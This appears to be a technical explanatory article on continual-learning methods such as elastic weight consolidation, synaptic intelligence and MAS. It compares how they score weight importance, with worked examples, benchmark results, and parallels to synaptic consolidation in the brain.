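MAS and the Fisher information give different scores in a simple linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is always 1 or −1 and x₂ is always 0.1 or −0.1. The MAS scores are the average sizes of the inputs, 1 and 0.1. If the model predicts a number with normally distributed errors of variance 1, the Fisher scores are the average squares of the inputs, 1 and 0.01. EWC would therefore penalize a change in w₁ 100 times as much as an equal change in w₂, while MAS would penalize it only 10 times as much.

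The exact MAS score requires a separate calculation for each of the network's outputs. Aljundi and colleagues also tried a shortcut that uses the slope of the squared length of the output vector. Over six runs, the average drop in accuracy on the first task was 0.51 percentage points with the full calculation and 0.50 with the shortcut.

MAS needs no labels, so it can calculate scores from whatever inputs the network receives in use. In one experiment, a network learned eight image-recognition tasks in a row, beginning with species of flowers, and the researchers calculated the scores only from pictures of a single species. By the end, the network's accuracy had fallen by 2% on that species and 8% on flowers as a whole. Its accuracy on the last task was 84%, compared with 69% when the scores protected more. The choice of inputs therefore determines what the network keeps, and MAS treats a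 weight as unimportant if it affects the output only for inputs missing from the sample.

Aljundi and colleagues also describe a local version that calculates scores for each layer separately. For a common type of unit, a weight's score is then proportional to the average product of the activities of the two units it connects. This resembles the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that connections between neurons in the brain grow stronger when the neurons are active together. The local version is faster to calculate but less accurate. On average, its performance on the first task fell by about 3%, compared with about 1% for the full version.

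### Where to put the anchor after two tasks

The derivation of EWC covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the weights the network had when it finished that task. They also note that the two penalties can be combined into an equivalent one.

Huszár objects that this counts the first task twice. While the network learned task B, a penalty pulled its weights towards the solution for task A, so the weights at the end of B are a compromise between the two. A penalty that keeps the network near those weights already includes what A requires, and a second penalty centred on A's solution adds A's influence again.

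Consider a network with one weight and three tasks whose losses are ½w², ½(w − 3)² and ½(w − 6)². Every importance score is 1, and so is λ. Training on A gives w = 0. Training on B with a penalty anchored at 0 gives 1.5, halfway between the two preferred values. For task C the approaches differ:

- With separate penalties anchored at 0 and 1.5, the weight ends at (6 + 0 + 1.5)/3 = 2.5.
- With a single penalty anchored at 1.5 and a score of 2, it ends at (6 + 2 × 1.5)/3 = 3.
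- Training on all three tasks together gives (0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3.

The single anchor reproduces joint training. Separate anchors give task A three times as much influence on the result as task B. Combining the two separate penalties into one doesn't remove this bias, because the combined penalty is anchored at 0.75 instead of 1.5. The disagreement is therefore about where the anchor should be, and the number of penalties affects only storage.

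Huszár also shows how to keep a separate penalty for each task without the bias, by shifting the anchors. In the example, B's anchor moves from 1.5 to 3, the value that B alone would prefer. Separate penalties are useful if the network may return to an old dataset, because the researcher can drop that dataset's penalty and train the network on it again.

Huszár (2018) published the criticism as a letter, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*, in the journal that had carried the EWC paper. He calls the method remarkably effective but says that its inventors derived the penalty for two tasks and extrapolated to more. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) replied in the same issue with *Reply to Huszár*, in whose full title they call the penalty "empirically valid". The two positions are compatible, because a penalty can work well in experiments without following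 from the derivation. Huszár had also noted that tuning λ separately for each task could hide the bias.

### Online EWC

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, adopted the single anchor and added gradual forgetting. Their method, online EWC, keeps one set of anchors and one set of scores, F*. After each task t it updates every score by

F*ₜ = γF*ₜ₋₁ + Fₜ,

where Fₜ is the Fisher information for the latest task and γ is a constant slightly below 1. The next task's penalty is ½ Σ γF*ₜ(w − w*ₜ)², with the anchor w*ₜ at the most recent weights. Each new task therefore reduces the influence of all earlier ones by the factor γ. With γ = 0.95, the first of 50 tasks counts for about 8% of its original weight by the time the network learns the last.

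Schwarz and colleagues include the decay deliberately, because a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity and they prefer that it forget old tasks gradually. They also rescale the Fisher information so that each task counts equally. Otherwise, weights would get higher importance scores from a game in which the network always chose the same action in a given situation than from one in which its choices varied, regardless of which game mattered more.

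Online EWC is approximate because it reuses old importance scores, which describe how sensitive the network was at earlier weights. Recalculating them at the new anchor would be ideal but would require the old data.

Schwarz and colleagues compared separate anchors with a single one (online EWC) on five digit tasks, using a very small network and no tuning. With only 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, separate anchors gave higher accuracy on every task. With 10,000 steps, separate anchors made it harder to retain the most recent tasks, while online EWC did poorly on the older ones. Huszár's argument depends on training each task to completion, so that the latest weights are the best compromise. When training stops early they may not be, and a separate anchor for the first task can then be useful. The results support both sides in part, though results from such a small network are weak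 evidence about large ones.

### The first results on digits and images

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on the shuffled handwritten digits described earlier, known as permuted MNIST. Each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed order, so the tasks are equally hard but need different solutions. Earlier researchers had used dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, and achieved reasonable results on no more than two shuffled tasks. With EWC, a network learned a much longer series, and its average error grew only modestly.

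The scores also gave some indication of how the tasks shared the network's weights. Two tasks that differed only slightly depended on similar weights throughout the network. With more thorough shuffling, the tasks depended on different weights in the early layers, which process the pixels, but still shared weights near the output, where the ten possible answers were the same.

Zenke and colleagues obtained similar results with SI. On ten permuted tasks, their network did only slightly worse than one trained on all the data at once, and about as well as EWC. They also used split MNIST, which extends the earlier example of zeros and ones, then twos and threes, to all five pairs of digits. By the end, accuracy on the first two tasks had fallen to about 50% without the penalty but only slightly with it. The network had a separate set of outputs for each pair of digits, which made the test considerably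 easier because it never had to identify which pair an image came from.

In the third test, a network learned to classify photographs, first in the ten categories of a dataset called CIFAR-10, then in five groups of ten categories from CIFAR-100. On the later groups, the network with SI matched or beat networks trained from scratch on one group alone. Its earlier training probably helped, since each of these groups had only a tenth as many examples per category as CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 itself, which had plenty of examples, the network trained on it alone did better.

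The MAS paper compared all three methods on pairs of tasks drawn from photographs of flowers, birds and indoor scenes, starting from a network that had already trained on a large image collection. Averaging its four pairs gives these results:

| Method | Drop in first-task accuracy | Second-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.6 points | 55.4% |
| SI | 1.7 points | 53.6% |
| EWC | 1.2 points | 53.4% |
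| MAS | 0.8 points | 53.1% |

All three methods prevented most of the forgetting but reduced performance on the new task by about two points. MAS forgot least, but the methods rank in exactly the opposite order in the second column. The differences are so small that the ranking may depend as much on the strength of each penalty as on the quality of the importance scores. As in split MNIST, the researchers told the network which task each test image belonged to. On the longer series of eight tasks, MAS had a clearer lead, with an average drop of 0.49% and accuracy about 2% higher than SI's.

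### Atari games and fifty alphabets

In a harder test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, on ten Atari games in turn. They drew the games at random from 19 that such a network could learn to human level when trained on one game alone. They trained the network on each game several times, in a random order. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10.

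Without EWC, the network's total game score stayed below 1, and it never managed to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several games, though its total score remained below that of ten separate networks trained on one game each. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that some weights with low importance scores mattered more than those scores implied.

The network achieved this by combining EWC with a module for recognising which game it was playing, a separate store of recent experience for each game, and a few weights reserved for each game. The penalty protected a game only after 20 million frames of play. Giving the network the game's identity, instead of having the module infer it, improved the results only modestly.

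Schwarz and colleagues give a clearer measure of the gap to separate training. They trained networks to recognise handwritten characters from 50 alphabets in the Omniglot collection, one alphabet at a time. Some networks repeated the whole series, for up to five passes in total. The last column gives the number of values each method has to store.

| Method | Average after one pass | Average after five passes | Stored values |
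|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 0.4 million |
| EWC with separate penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| No protection | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.2 million |

After one pass, online EWC recovered about 70% of the gap between no protection and separate networks. Its lead over the original version was smaller than the variation between alphabet orders. Repeated passes helped the unprotected network most, because they gave it the old data again, as replay does.

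EWC can also protect old tasks at the expense of new ones. In a series of six Atari games, Schwarz and colleagues measured how well a network learned a new game, as a percentage of the score of a network trained on that game alone. A network with EWC reached 55% after one earlier game and 54% after five, while an unprotected network reached 117% and 98%. They attribute EWC's shortfall to accumulating penalties that leave the weights too little freedom. But the shortfall was about as large after one game as after five, so accumulation cannot be the whole explanation.

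## How far does the comparison between synapses and weights hold?

Researchers describe the link between these methods and the brain differently. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, writes that EWC takes "direct inspiration from neuroscience". Gido van de Ven, in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, calls it "loosely inspired" by theories of how the brain protects old skills. Zenke and colleagues call the weights in SI "intelligent synapses" but say they make no claim that biological synapses behave the same way. These descriptions are compatible, because a biological idea can inspire a method that works quite differently.

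The table compares synaptic tagging, together with the effects of arousal, to the three importance penalties.

| | Tagging and arousal | EWC, SI and MAS |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the mark | Recent activity at the synapse | The weight's estimated effect on the old loss or outputs |
| When | During the activity | At the end of a task, though SI keeps its tally during training |
| Signals from outside the task | PRPs from other events, and neuromodulators | None |
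| Later events | Can stabilise an earlier change, usually within an hour or two | Can add scores of their own, but don't revise the earlier ones |
| What the mark does | Helps a recent change to last | Resists any move away from the anchor |
| Fading | Tags fade within hours | Scores remain unless the researcher adds a decay |
| Competition | Synapses can compete for PRPs | Weights do not share a limited supply of protection |

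SI is closer to biology than the table suggests. Zenke and Laborieux point out that in plain gradient descent its tally amounts to the sum of the squares of a weight's changes. A real synapse would have that information, whereas they find it hard to conceive how a synapse could compute the Fisher information. However, a synapse using SI would have to keep its tally for as long as the old skill mattered, and a synaptic tag lasts only an hour or two.

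SI also needs a signal that a task has ended, because it updates its scores and anchor only then. Outside the laboratory, tasks often blend into one another. Zenke and Laborieux give the example of driving through mountains that gradually turn into desert.

Cichon and Gan's work on dendritic branches suggests that brains may also protect skills by storing them separately. EWC has no equivalent, but context-dependent gating does something similar. It uses a signal for the current task to switch off some of the units in each layer, so different tasks use partly different weights. In results that Zenke and Laborieux review, gating alone did poorly on a long series of shuffled digit tasks, but gating combined with SI did better than the other methods tested.

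Any memory system of limited size has to forget something, so the fading of tags isn't necessarily a weakness. A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, stores each memory as a pattern of active and inactive units. It can hold about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or roughly 138 in a network of 1,000 units. Beyond that limit it can't recall any of them, a failure that letting old patterns decay prevents. *On-device synaptic memory consolidation using Fowler-Nordheim quantum-tunneling* argues that a network with EWC has a similar problem near its capacity, where it can neither retrieve old memories nor store new ones. Online EWC avoids some of this by letting its scores decay.

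Limited capacity also affects the two mechanisms differently. When PRPs are scarce, protecting one synapse may leave another unprotected. In EWC, every weight's importance score can rise at once, but this makes it harder for the network to learn anything new.

### A rare, vital lesson and a common, trivial one

The main difference is that EWC protects weights according to their influence on the network's outputs on earlier tasks, whereas the brain protects synapses according to their recent activity, especially activity close to an arousing event.

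Suppose a mushroom picker spends her days sorting edible mushrooms by size. A companion stops her just as she is about to eat a deadly white one. Perhaps only one in a thousand mushrooms she finds will be that kind, but forgetting it could kill her, whereas forgetting how to sort would be a minor nuisance.

Her fright releases noradrenaline and cortisol just after she has looked at the white mushroom. If the synapses involved are tagged, they have a good chance of capturing PRPs, so this one event may be enough for a lasting memory. The tags from an ordinary day's sorting may fade without capturing PRPs, although daily practice gives those synapses many more chances to do so.

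Suppose a network learns both lessons from 1,000 photographs, only one of which shows the deadly mushroom. One weight affects only the answer for that photograph, and another affects only the sorting. Suppose also that the squared slope in the Fisher information is 4 for each weight on the photographs where it matters and 0 on the rest. The score averaged over all the photographs is then 0.004 for the first weight and about 4 for the second.

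If later training pulls both weights from an anchor of 1 towards −1, as in the earlier example with λ = 1, the sorting weight stops at 0.60 and the weight for the deadly mushroom ends at −0.99. The network loses what it learned about the deadly mushroom but keeps most of what it learned about sorting, which matters far less. MAS would show the same bias, because it also averages over the inputs.

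Neither mechanism measures how harmful a mistake would be. If the picker had read about the white mushroom in a dull leaflet, the lesson would have been just as vital, but no fright would have helped her remember it. A developer could correct the network's bias by calculating the scores from equal numbers of deadly and edible mushrooms, which would give both weights a score of 2. The developer's judgement of what matters would then play the role that arousal plays in the picker.

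Zenke and colleagues mention that the chemical factors needed for lasting change may signal novelty or valence (whether something is good or bad), but SI has no such factor.

### Synapses that remember their own history

Other models start from the internal complexity of synapses. In the first section's calculation for two-strength synapses, a high chance of flipping made memories strong but short-lived, while a low chance made them weak but longer-lasting. *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* (Fusi, Drew and Abbott, 2005) avoids choosing a single value by letting each synapse's chance of changing depend on its history.

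In the cascade model introduced earlier, strengthening an already strong synapse moves it to a deeper level, where it is harder to weaken. If the chance of weakening halved at each level, for example, a synapse at the tenth level would be 512 times less likely to weaken than one at the first. A large population contains synapses at many depths, so the shallow ones can record new memories while the deep ones retain older ones.

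Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi later replaced the levels with a chain of continuous variables. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, explain the chain as a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in beaker k, uₖ, changes according to

Cₖ · duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ),

where Cₖ is the area of the beaker's base and gₖ is the width of the tube to the next beaker. The level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse, and learning adds liquid to it or removes some. Each beaker has twice the base area of the one before, and each tube is half as wide as the last. Each step along the chain is therefore about four times slower, and the tenth beaker responds roughly 260,000 times more slowly than the first.

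Suppose a weight has stayed at 1 for so long that all the beakers stand at that level. Brief new training then pushes the first beaker's level down to 0. The levels in the deeper beakers have barely changed, so liquid flows back and the weight rises again. If the new training continues long enough, the deeper beakers drain too and the old value is lost. The flow acts like EWC's spring, except that the anchor slowly follows the weight. The tubes are the same for every weight, so there is no importance score.

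These designs greatly slow the loss of old memories, which would otherwise be exponential. After t later memories, the strength of a memory's trace is roughly proportional to 1/t in the cascade model and to 1/√t in the chain. *Complex synapses as efficient memory systems* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) reports that the number of memories its model can store grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, whereas in earlier models it grew only with the square root. The table applies these scaling laws, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

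| Type of synapse | Trace left after 100 later memories | Lifetime with 1 million synapses | Lifetime with 100 million synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, q = 0.1 | 0.005% | 46 memories | 69 memories |
| Cascade | 1% | 1,000 memories | 10,000 memories |
| Benna–Fusi chain | 10% | 1 million memories | 100 million memories |

The differences between the rows are very large, though the exact figures mean little. According to *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, Benna and Fusi also showed that the chain is nearly as good as any synapse with a limited range of strengths can be.

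These calculations assume that an ideal observer can read every synapse and that memories are random, unrelated and occur only once each. Zenke and Laborieux say that the cascade model has had limited success in deep networks, possibly because real memories resemble one another and the upward and downward changes in weights don't balance.

It is also unclear how well the models describe real synapses. *Storing and retrieving long-term memories* (2018) notes that the cascade model is often criticized as too abstract, and considers the chain even more abstract. It defends the cascade model with an experiment on a single synapse between two cells. In a variant of the model, the first signals after strong stimulation build up a long-lasting trace in the deepest levels, which could explain the result. This supports the model somewhat, but less than a successful prediction would.

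Neither model would solve the mushroom picker's problem. Years of sorting would move the relevant synapses deep into the cascade, but a single fright would leave the synapses it changed near the top.

### Testing the chain in learning agents

Kaplanis and colleagues tested the chain in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Their first agent moved around a grid of 100 squares and kept a table of how much reward it expected from each action on each square. Every 10,000 attempts, the researchers moved the reward to the opposite corner. An agent without chains took a long time to relearn the route after each move. When every entry in the table had a chain of three variables, the agent relearned much faster, because the deeper variables still recorded the value of the other corner.

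One version of this agent had something like a synaptic tag: an eligibility trace, which some reinforcement learning algorithms use as a temporary record of the actions the agent has just taken. An action's trace started at 1 and lost 19% at each step, so after ten steps it had fallen to about 0.12. Kaplanis and colleagues made the flow into the deeper variables proportional to this trace, so that the agent consolidated only what it had recently used. This version found the reward fastest after a move, though the comparison used only three runs of each agent.

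They then gave each weight of a neural network a chain of 30 variables. The network alternated between balancing a pole on a moving cart and catching falling objects. Ordinary networks learned to balance the pole at first, but after training on the catching game they relearned it with great difficulty or not at all. The network with chains relearned it quickly every time. This was an easier test than those in the EWC experiments, because it measured how fast the network relearned a task rather than how well it performed before further practice.

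The chain also reduced the need for replay within a single task. Networks that learned only from their latest experience usually mastered pole balancing with chains, but never became reliable without them. The more lifelike synapse was not always more useful, however. In the catching game, the ordinary network managed without replay and learned slightly faster than the one with chains. In early experiments on Atari games, networks with chains struggled to match ordinary ones, and Kaplanis and colleagues did not know why.

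A version of the cascade idea has worked in networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The training algorithm stores a hidden number for each weight, and the sign of that number sets the weight. Zenke and Laborieux describe 2021 work in which Laborieux and others found that the hidden numbers grew larger in magnitude for more important weights. They then made weights with large hidden numbers harder to flip. On six shuffled digit tasks, the network performed about as well as one with EWC, and training did not require a signal marking when one task ended and the next began.

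### Weights with error bars

EWC calculates each weight's precision once, at the end of a task. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, instead give every weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and update both throughout training. They call the method Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU). Its rule for the mean is

change in μ = −σ² × slope of the loss + σ²(μ₀ − μ) / (Nσ₀²).

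The first term is gradient descent with σ² as the learning rate, so a weight changes more readily when its value is more uncertain. The second term is meant to make the network forget, and it does so by pulling the mean back towards μ₀. Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the network has seen any data. N is the number of recent batches of data the network is meant to remember, and a smaller N makes it forget faster.

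A similar rule updates σ. With unchanging data, σ² settles at

1 / (NH + 1/σ₀²),

where H is the curvature of the loss for that weight. Take the importance scores from the earlier two-weight example, 4 and 0.01, as the curvatures, and let N = 100 and σ₀ = 1. Then σ² is about 0.0025 for the important weight and 0.5 for the unimportant one, so the same slope moves the unimportant weight 200 times as far. If N were infinite, σ² would keep shrinking towards zero for both weights and the network would eventually stop learning, a failure known as catastrophic remembering.

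Bonnet and colleagues tested MESU on 200 shuffled digit tasks with a small network. MESU averaged 91.4% accuracy on the tasks within its memory window, compared with 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for SI. A similar method without forgetting was so rigid by the end that it reached only about 70% on new tasks. MESU should do best within its window, but Bonnet and colleagues report that it remained competitive on older tasks too.

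MESU also did better than EWC and SI on 8 of 11 image tasks from the CIFAR datasets. The gap grew when the researchers cut each task into 16 parts and mixed the parts of different tasks. EWC and SI did much worse in this test because they depend on clear boundaries between tasks, which MESU does not need. However, MESU has to sample the weights repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation in very large networks, and it eventually discards old tasks whether or not they still matter. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to two-valued weights and describes a similar trade-off, in which a short window speeds up forgetting and a long one can make the network rigid.

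MESU's rules closely resemble a hypothesis, proposed by Aitchison and others, that each real synapse tracks the uncertainty in its own strength and changes faster when that uncertainty is higher. Bonnet and colleagues say that this model compares well with electrical recordings from neurons. In the model, a synapse's uncertainty falls at a rate that depends on the square of the incoming neuron's activity.

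A synapse's activity therefore sometimes indicates its importance. If a neuron simply adds up its inputs, like the linear model used earlier to compare MAS with EWC, a long record of activity would be a good measure of how much the output depends on each synapse. But when the neuron's output passes through many other neurons before it affects behaviour, a very active synapse may have little influence on what the animal does. Even in the simple neuron, a tag would be a poor substitute for the long record because it reflects only the last hour or two.

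### Models of tagging, reward and surprise

None of the models described so far includes PRPs, but researchers have modelled tagging and capture directly, at first in single synapses. Zenke and Laborieux describe a 2008 model by Clopath and others in which the state of a synapse behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Stimulation and PRPs change the landscape, and a lasting change in the synapse corresponds to the ball settling in the other valley. Later models needed several hidden variables of this kind to reproduce the full range of experiments.

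Some simulations put such synapses into networks. Luboeinski and Tetzlaff (2021) modelled a network that stores a memory as a group of strongly connected neurons, and found that tagging and capture substantially improved later recall. In an earlier simulation by Zenke, Agnes and Gerstner (2015), a network learned to respond to three stimuli with three different groups of neurons. Consolidation mattered most at the synapses that carried the stimuli into the network. Without consolidation, those synapses weakened because the groups stayed active even without a stimulus. Eventually only one group remained active, whatever the stimulus.

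These simulations suggest that consolidation helps a network keep simple memories and recall them correctly. They did not test whether tagging protects one skill while the network learns another, which is the problem EWC addresses. Zenke and Laborieux wrote in 2024 that neither reconsolidation nor cross-tagging, in which synapses active in one event use PRPs from another, had an apparent counterpart in continual learning methods for deep networks.

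Reward has a more direct role in *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses*, which uses cascade synapses in a model that chooses between actions. When an action earns a reward, weak synapses that favoured it may become strong, and strong ones may move to a deeper, less changeable level. When it earns nothing, those synapses may weaken. A separate system that detects surprise guides the learning. The depth of a synapse therefore reflects how often it has contributed to rewarded choices, which is closer to significance than activity alone. But the model still relies on repetition, because a single reward moves a synapse down by at most one level.

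Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that a signal like dopamine, or importance scores from methods such as EWC, could control how fast liquid flows between the beakers in the chain. They tested neither idea. In the mushroom example, a danger signal could widen the tubes just after the network saw the one photograph of the deadly mushroom, so that what it learned from that single example reached the deeper beakers. Unless something restricted the signal to the right weights, it would also consolidate whatever else the network had just learned.

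## Do the scores measure importance correctly?

EWC, SI and MAS use gradients to estimate a weight's importance, but they don't test the estimate. A direct test is to change the weights and measure the effect on performance.

### A test with random noise

Kirkpatrick and colleagues ran such a check on EWC's scores. They trained a network on a single Atari game, then added random noise to its weights as it played, drawing new noise at every time step. They distributed the noise in three ways:

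- equally across all the weights
- mainly on weights with low importance scores, to imitate the changes that EWC allows
- only where the Fisher information implied that changes would not affect the network's output at all

The network tolerated the second kind of noise better than the first whichever game it had learned, so the scores contain information about importance. The third kind should have been harmless, but it did as much damage as the second. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought EWC's main limitation was probably that it underestimated how much some weights mattered.

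The experiment doesn't explain the overconfidence. Slopes predict the effects of only small changes, and the noise may have been too large. Changes that are harmless one at a time may also do damage together. Or the scores may be inaccurate, since their accuracy depends partly on how researchers calculate them.

### Four versions of the Fisher information

The Fisher information is an average over old inputs and over the labels that the network might give them. Gido van de Ven's *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* compares four ways of calculating its diagonal:

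- **Exact:** for each input, square the slope for every possible label, and weight each square by the probability that the network gives that label.
- **Sampled label:** draw one label at random from the network's predictions and square the slope for that label.
- **True label:** square the slope for the correct label in the data. This is the empirical Fisher.
- **Batched:** use true labels, but combine the slopes for a batch of examples before squaring.

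Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. It gets this probability from a raw output called a logit. If the logit rises slightly, the log probability of the correct class changes at a rate of 0.01, and that of the other class at a rate of −0.99. The values for the logit are therefore:

exact: 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

true label: 0.01² = 0.0001

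Almost all of the exact value comes from the label to which the network assigns a low probability, and the true-label version ignores that label. Sampling a label gives the right answer on average, but the estimate is very noisy because the unlikely label comes up only once in 100 draws. With 500 examples like this one, the standard error would be about 44% of the exact value.

Chaudhry and colleagues recommended true labels because they require less computation. They argued that a well-trained network's predictions approach the real labels, so the two versions should behave similarly. Both the exact value and the true-label value approach zero as the network becomes more confident, but the true-label value does so much faster. The exact value is 99 times as large as the true-label value at a probability of 0.99 and 999 times as large at 0.999.

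If this factor were the same for every example, a different penalty strength, λ, would correct for it. But the difference is much smaller at a probability of 0.6, where the exact value is 0.24 and the true-label value is 0.16. Suppose one weight affects only an example at 0.6 and another affects only an example at 0.99, with equal influence on the logit. The first weight's score is about 24 times the second's in the exact version and 1,600 times in the true-label version. Using true labels therefore concentrates protection on the weights that affect the examples the network was least sure of.

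The batched version has a further problem, because slopes in opposite directions cancel. If a weight's slope is +1 for one example and −1 for another, squaring first gives an average of 1, but averaging first gives 0. For random batches of b examples, Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, derives the expected result:

batched score = (1/b) × true-label score + ((b − 1)/b) × (overall slope)².

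The overall slope, which is the average over all the data, should be close to zero by the end of training, so with batches of 128 the scores are about 1/128 of their true-label values. A larger λ can correct for that, but not for an overall slope that is still well above zero for some weights. If the true-label score is 1 and the overall slope is 0.1, the batched score is about 0.018, and more than half of it comes from the overall slope. That part reflects that training was still changing the weight, rather than how much individual predictions depend on it.

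Programmers probably adopted the batched version for convenience, since the software library PyTorch normally provides only the combined slope for a batch. Two popular toolkits for continual learning, Avalanche and PyCIL, calculate EWC's scores this way. Van de Ven therefore thinks the batched version is probably the most common in the field.

### How much the choice of version matters

Van de Ven tested the versions on split MNIST and on split CIFAR-10, which divides ten categories of photograph into five pairs. The network was always given the identity of the pair an image came from. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 runs, with the best λ for each version.

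| Version | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Total training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 seconds |
| Exact, 500 examples per task | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 seconds |
| Sampled label | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 seconds |
| True label | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 seconds |
| Batched | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 seconds |
| No EWC | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 seconds |

On CIFAR-10, the exact version beat the batched one by about 1.5 percentage points, or a tenth of the total benefit from EWC. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so if the runs were independent, the evidence for even this difference is modest. Still, the exact calculation on 500 examples took no longer than the batched one on all the data, so there is little reason to prefer batching. Van de Ven recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

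The versions differed much more in their best λ. On split MNIST, it was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact version. A researcher who copies λ from a paper that used another version may therefore get almost no penalty, or one so strong that the network can't learn.

In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) show how much the wrong scale can reduce accuracy. They replaced the Fisher information with the running averages of each weight's squared slopes that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75.30% when they multiplied these averages by a large constant, almost the same as with Fisher scores (75.96%). Without this step, accuracy fell to 61.53%, no better than their baseline without Fisher information (61.82%). Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change their relative sizes,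 so the unscaled scores were just as informative, but they made the penalty too weak to help.

### Why noise helps synaptic intelligence

SI's tally includes noise from small batches as well as each weight's contribution to the fall in the loss. When Benzing separated the two, the noise was five to six times as large as the contribution.

He then tested which part of SI made it work. One version removed the bias by taking the slope from a different batch than the one that determined the weight change. Another kept only the noise, multiplying each weight change by the difference between the slopes from two batches. The second version contains no information about how much the loss fell, so it should fail if SI works for the reason its inventors gave.

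| Version of SI | Shuffled digits | CIFAR tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Noise only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Noise removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |

The noise-only version did at least as well as the original, and removing the noise made SI worse. The standard errors were between 0.1 and 0.3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Noise can indicate importance because a weight's slope varies most from batch to batch when individual predictions depend heavily on it, even if their effects cancel on average. The Fisher information measures much the same variation. To see the connection, let v be Adam's running average of a weight's squared slopes. Adam divides each step by √v, so a typical contribution to the tally is proportional to

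squared slope / √v ≈ v / √v = √v.

Since v is a rough estimate of the Fisher information, SI's scores are roughly proportional to its square root. On the digit tasks, SI's scores correlated almost perfectly with √v. The correlation was weaker on the later CIFAR tasks, which Benzing attributes to the strong penalty.

If this explanation is right, larger batches should harm SI because they average out more of the noise. When Benzing increased the batch size from 256 to 2,048, SI's accuracy on the CIFAR tasks fell from 74.4% to 70.0%. A method that used √v as the score, with a correction for large batches, stayed at about 74%.

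MAS also approximates the square root of the Fisher information, because it averages the absolute sizes of slopes rather than their squares. If the slopes follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average size is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square. In the linear model used earlier to compare the methods, the MAS scores of 1 and 0.1 are the square roots of the Fisher scores of 1 and 0.01. In Benzing's networks, the correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher information was about 0.9 on the digit tasks and close to 1 on the CIFAR tasks.

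The square root has no clear theoretical justification, but it seems to do little harm. On the CIFAR tasks, accuracy was 73.7% with MAS, 73.5% with the square root of the Fisher information and 73.1% with the Fisher information itself. The earlier example of two competing tasks suggests why. Its importance scores were 4 and 0.01, so their square roots are 2 and 0.1. The table compares the results at the same average penalty strength.

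| Scores | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 0.34 | 1.28 |
| Square root | 0.36 | 1.31 |
| Uniform | 0.89 | 1.78 |

The square root reduces the ratio between the scores from 400 to 20, which is still enough to hold the important weight in place and let the other change. A penalty may therefore work well with scores that are only roughly right.

### Confident networks and vanishing scores

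In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang argue that the errors are more serious. They analyse the last layer of a classifier, where each weight connects a unit to the logit for one class. EWC's score for a weight leading to class k is the average of

(pₖ − yₖ)² × h².

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, yₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and h is the activity of the unit. When the network confidently predicts the correct class, pₖ is close to yₖ for every class, so all the scores are close to zero. EWC then does little to protect what the network has learned best.

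This formula uses true labels. In the exact version, the first factor is pₖ(1 − pₖ), which also approaches zero as confidence rises, but much more slowly. Part of the problem that Liu and Chang attribute to the Fisher information therefore comes from the shortcut of using true labels.

Liu and Chang find the opposite fault in MAS, which can protect weights that hardly affect the answer. They call this redundant protection. Suppose the logits for three classes are 5, 0 and −10, and the first class is correct. The third class has a probability of less than one in a million, so a slight change in its logit would make no practical difference. But MAS scores depend on the size of each logit, whatever its sign, so the weights for the third class score twice as high as those for the correct one.

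The fault depends on treating logits as the network's output. Benzing calculated MAS from probabilities instead and reports that a version based on logits performed equally well. Redundant protection may therefore have little effect on performance, at least on the tasks he used.

Liu and Chang propose reversing the sign of every logit before calculating the importance scores, which makes greater confidence lead to a higher score. This affects only the scores, not the network's answers. In the two-class example, the probability of the correct class becomes 0.01 instead of 0.99, and the squared slope rises from 0.0001 to 0.98.

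The reversal doesn't always prevent redundant protection. In the three-class example, the reversed logits are −5, 0 and 10, and the squared slopes are about 1, 0 and 1, so the third class gets as much protection as the correct one. The problem is smaller when many wrong classes have similar logits, because the slope is divided among them. With 99 such classes, each would have a squared slope of about 0.0001. The reversed scores also no longer estimate the Fisher information, so EWC's derivation from Bayes' rule does not support them, and the evidence for them is experimental.

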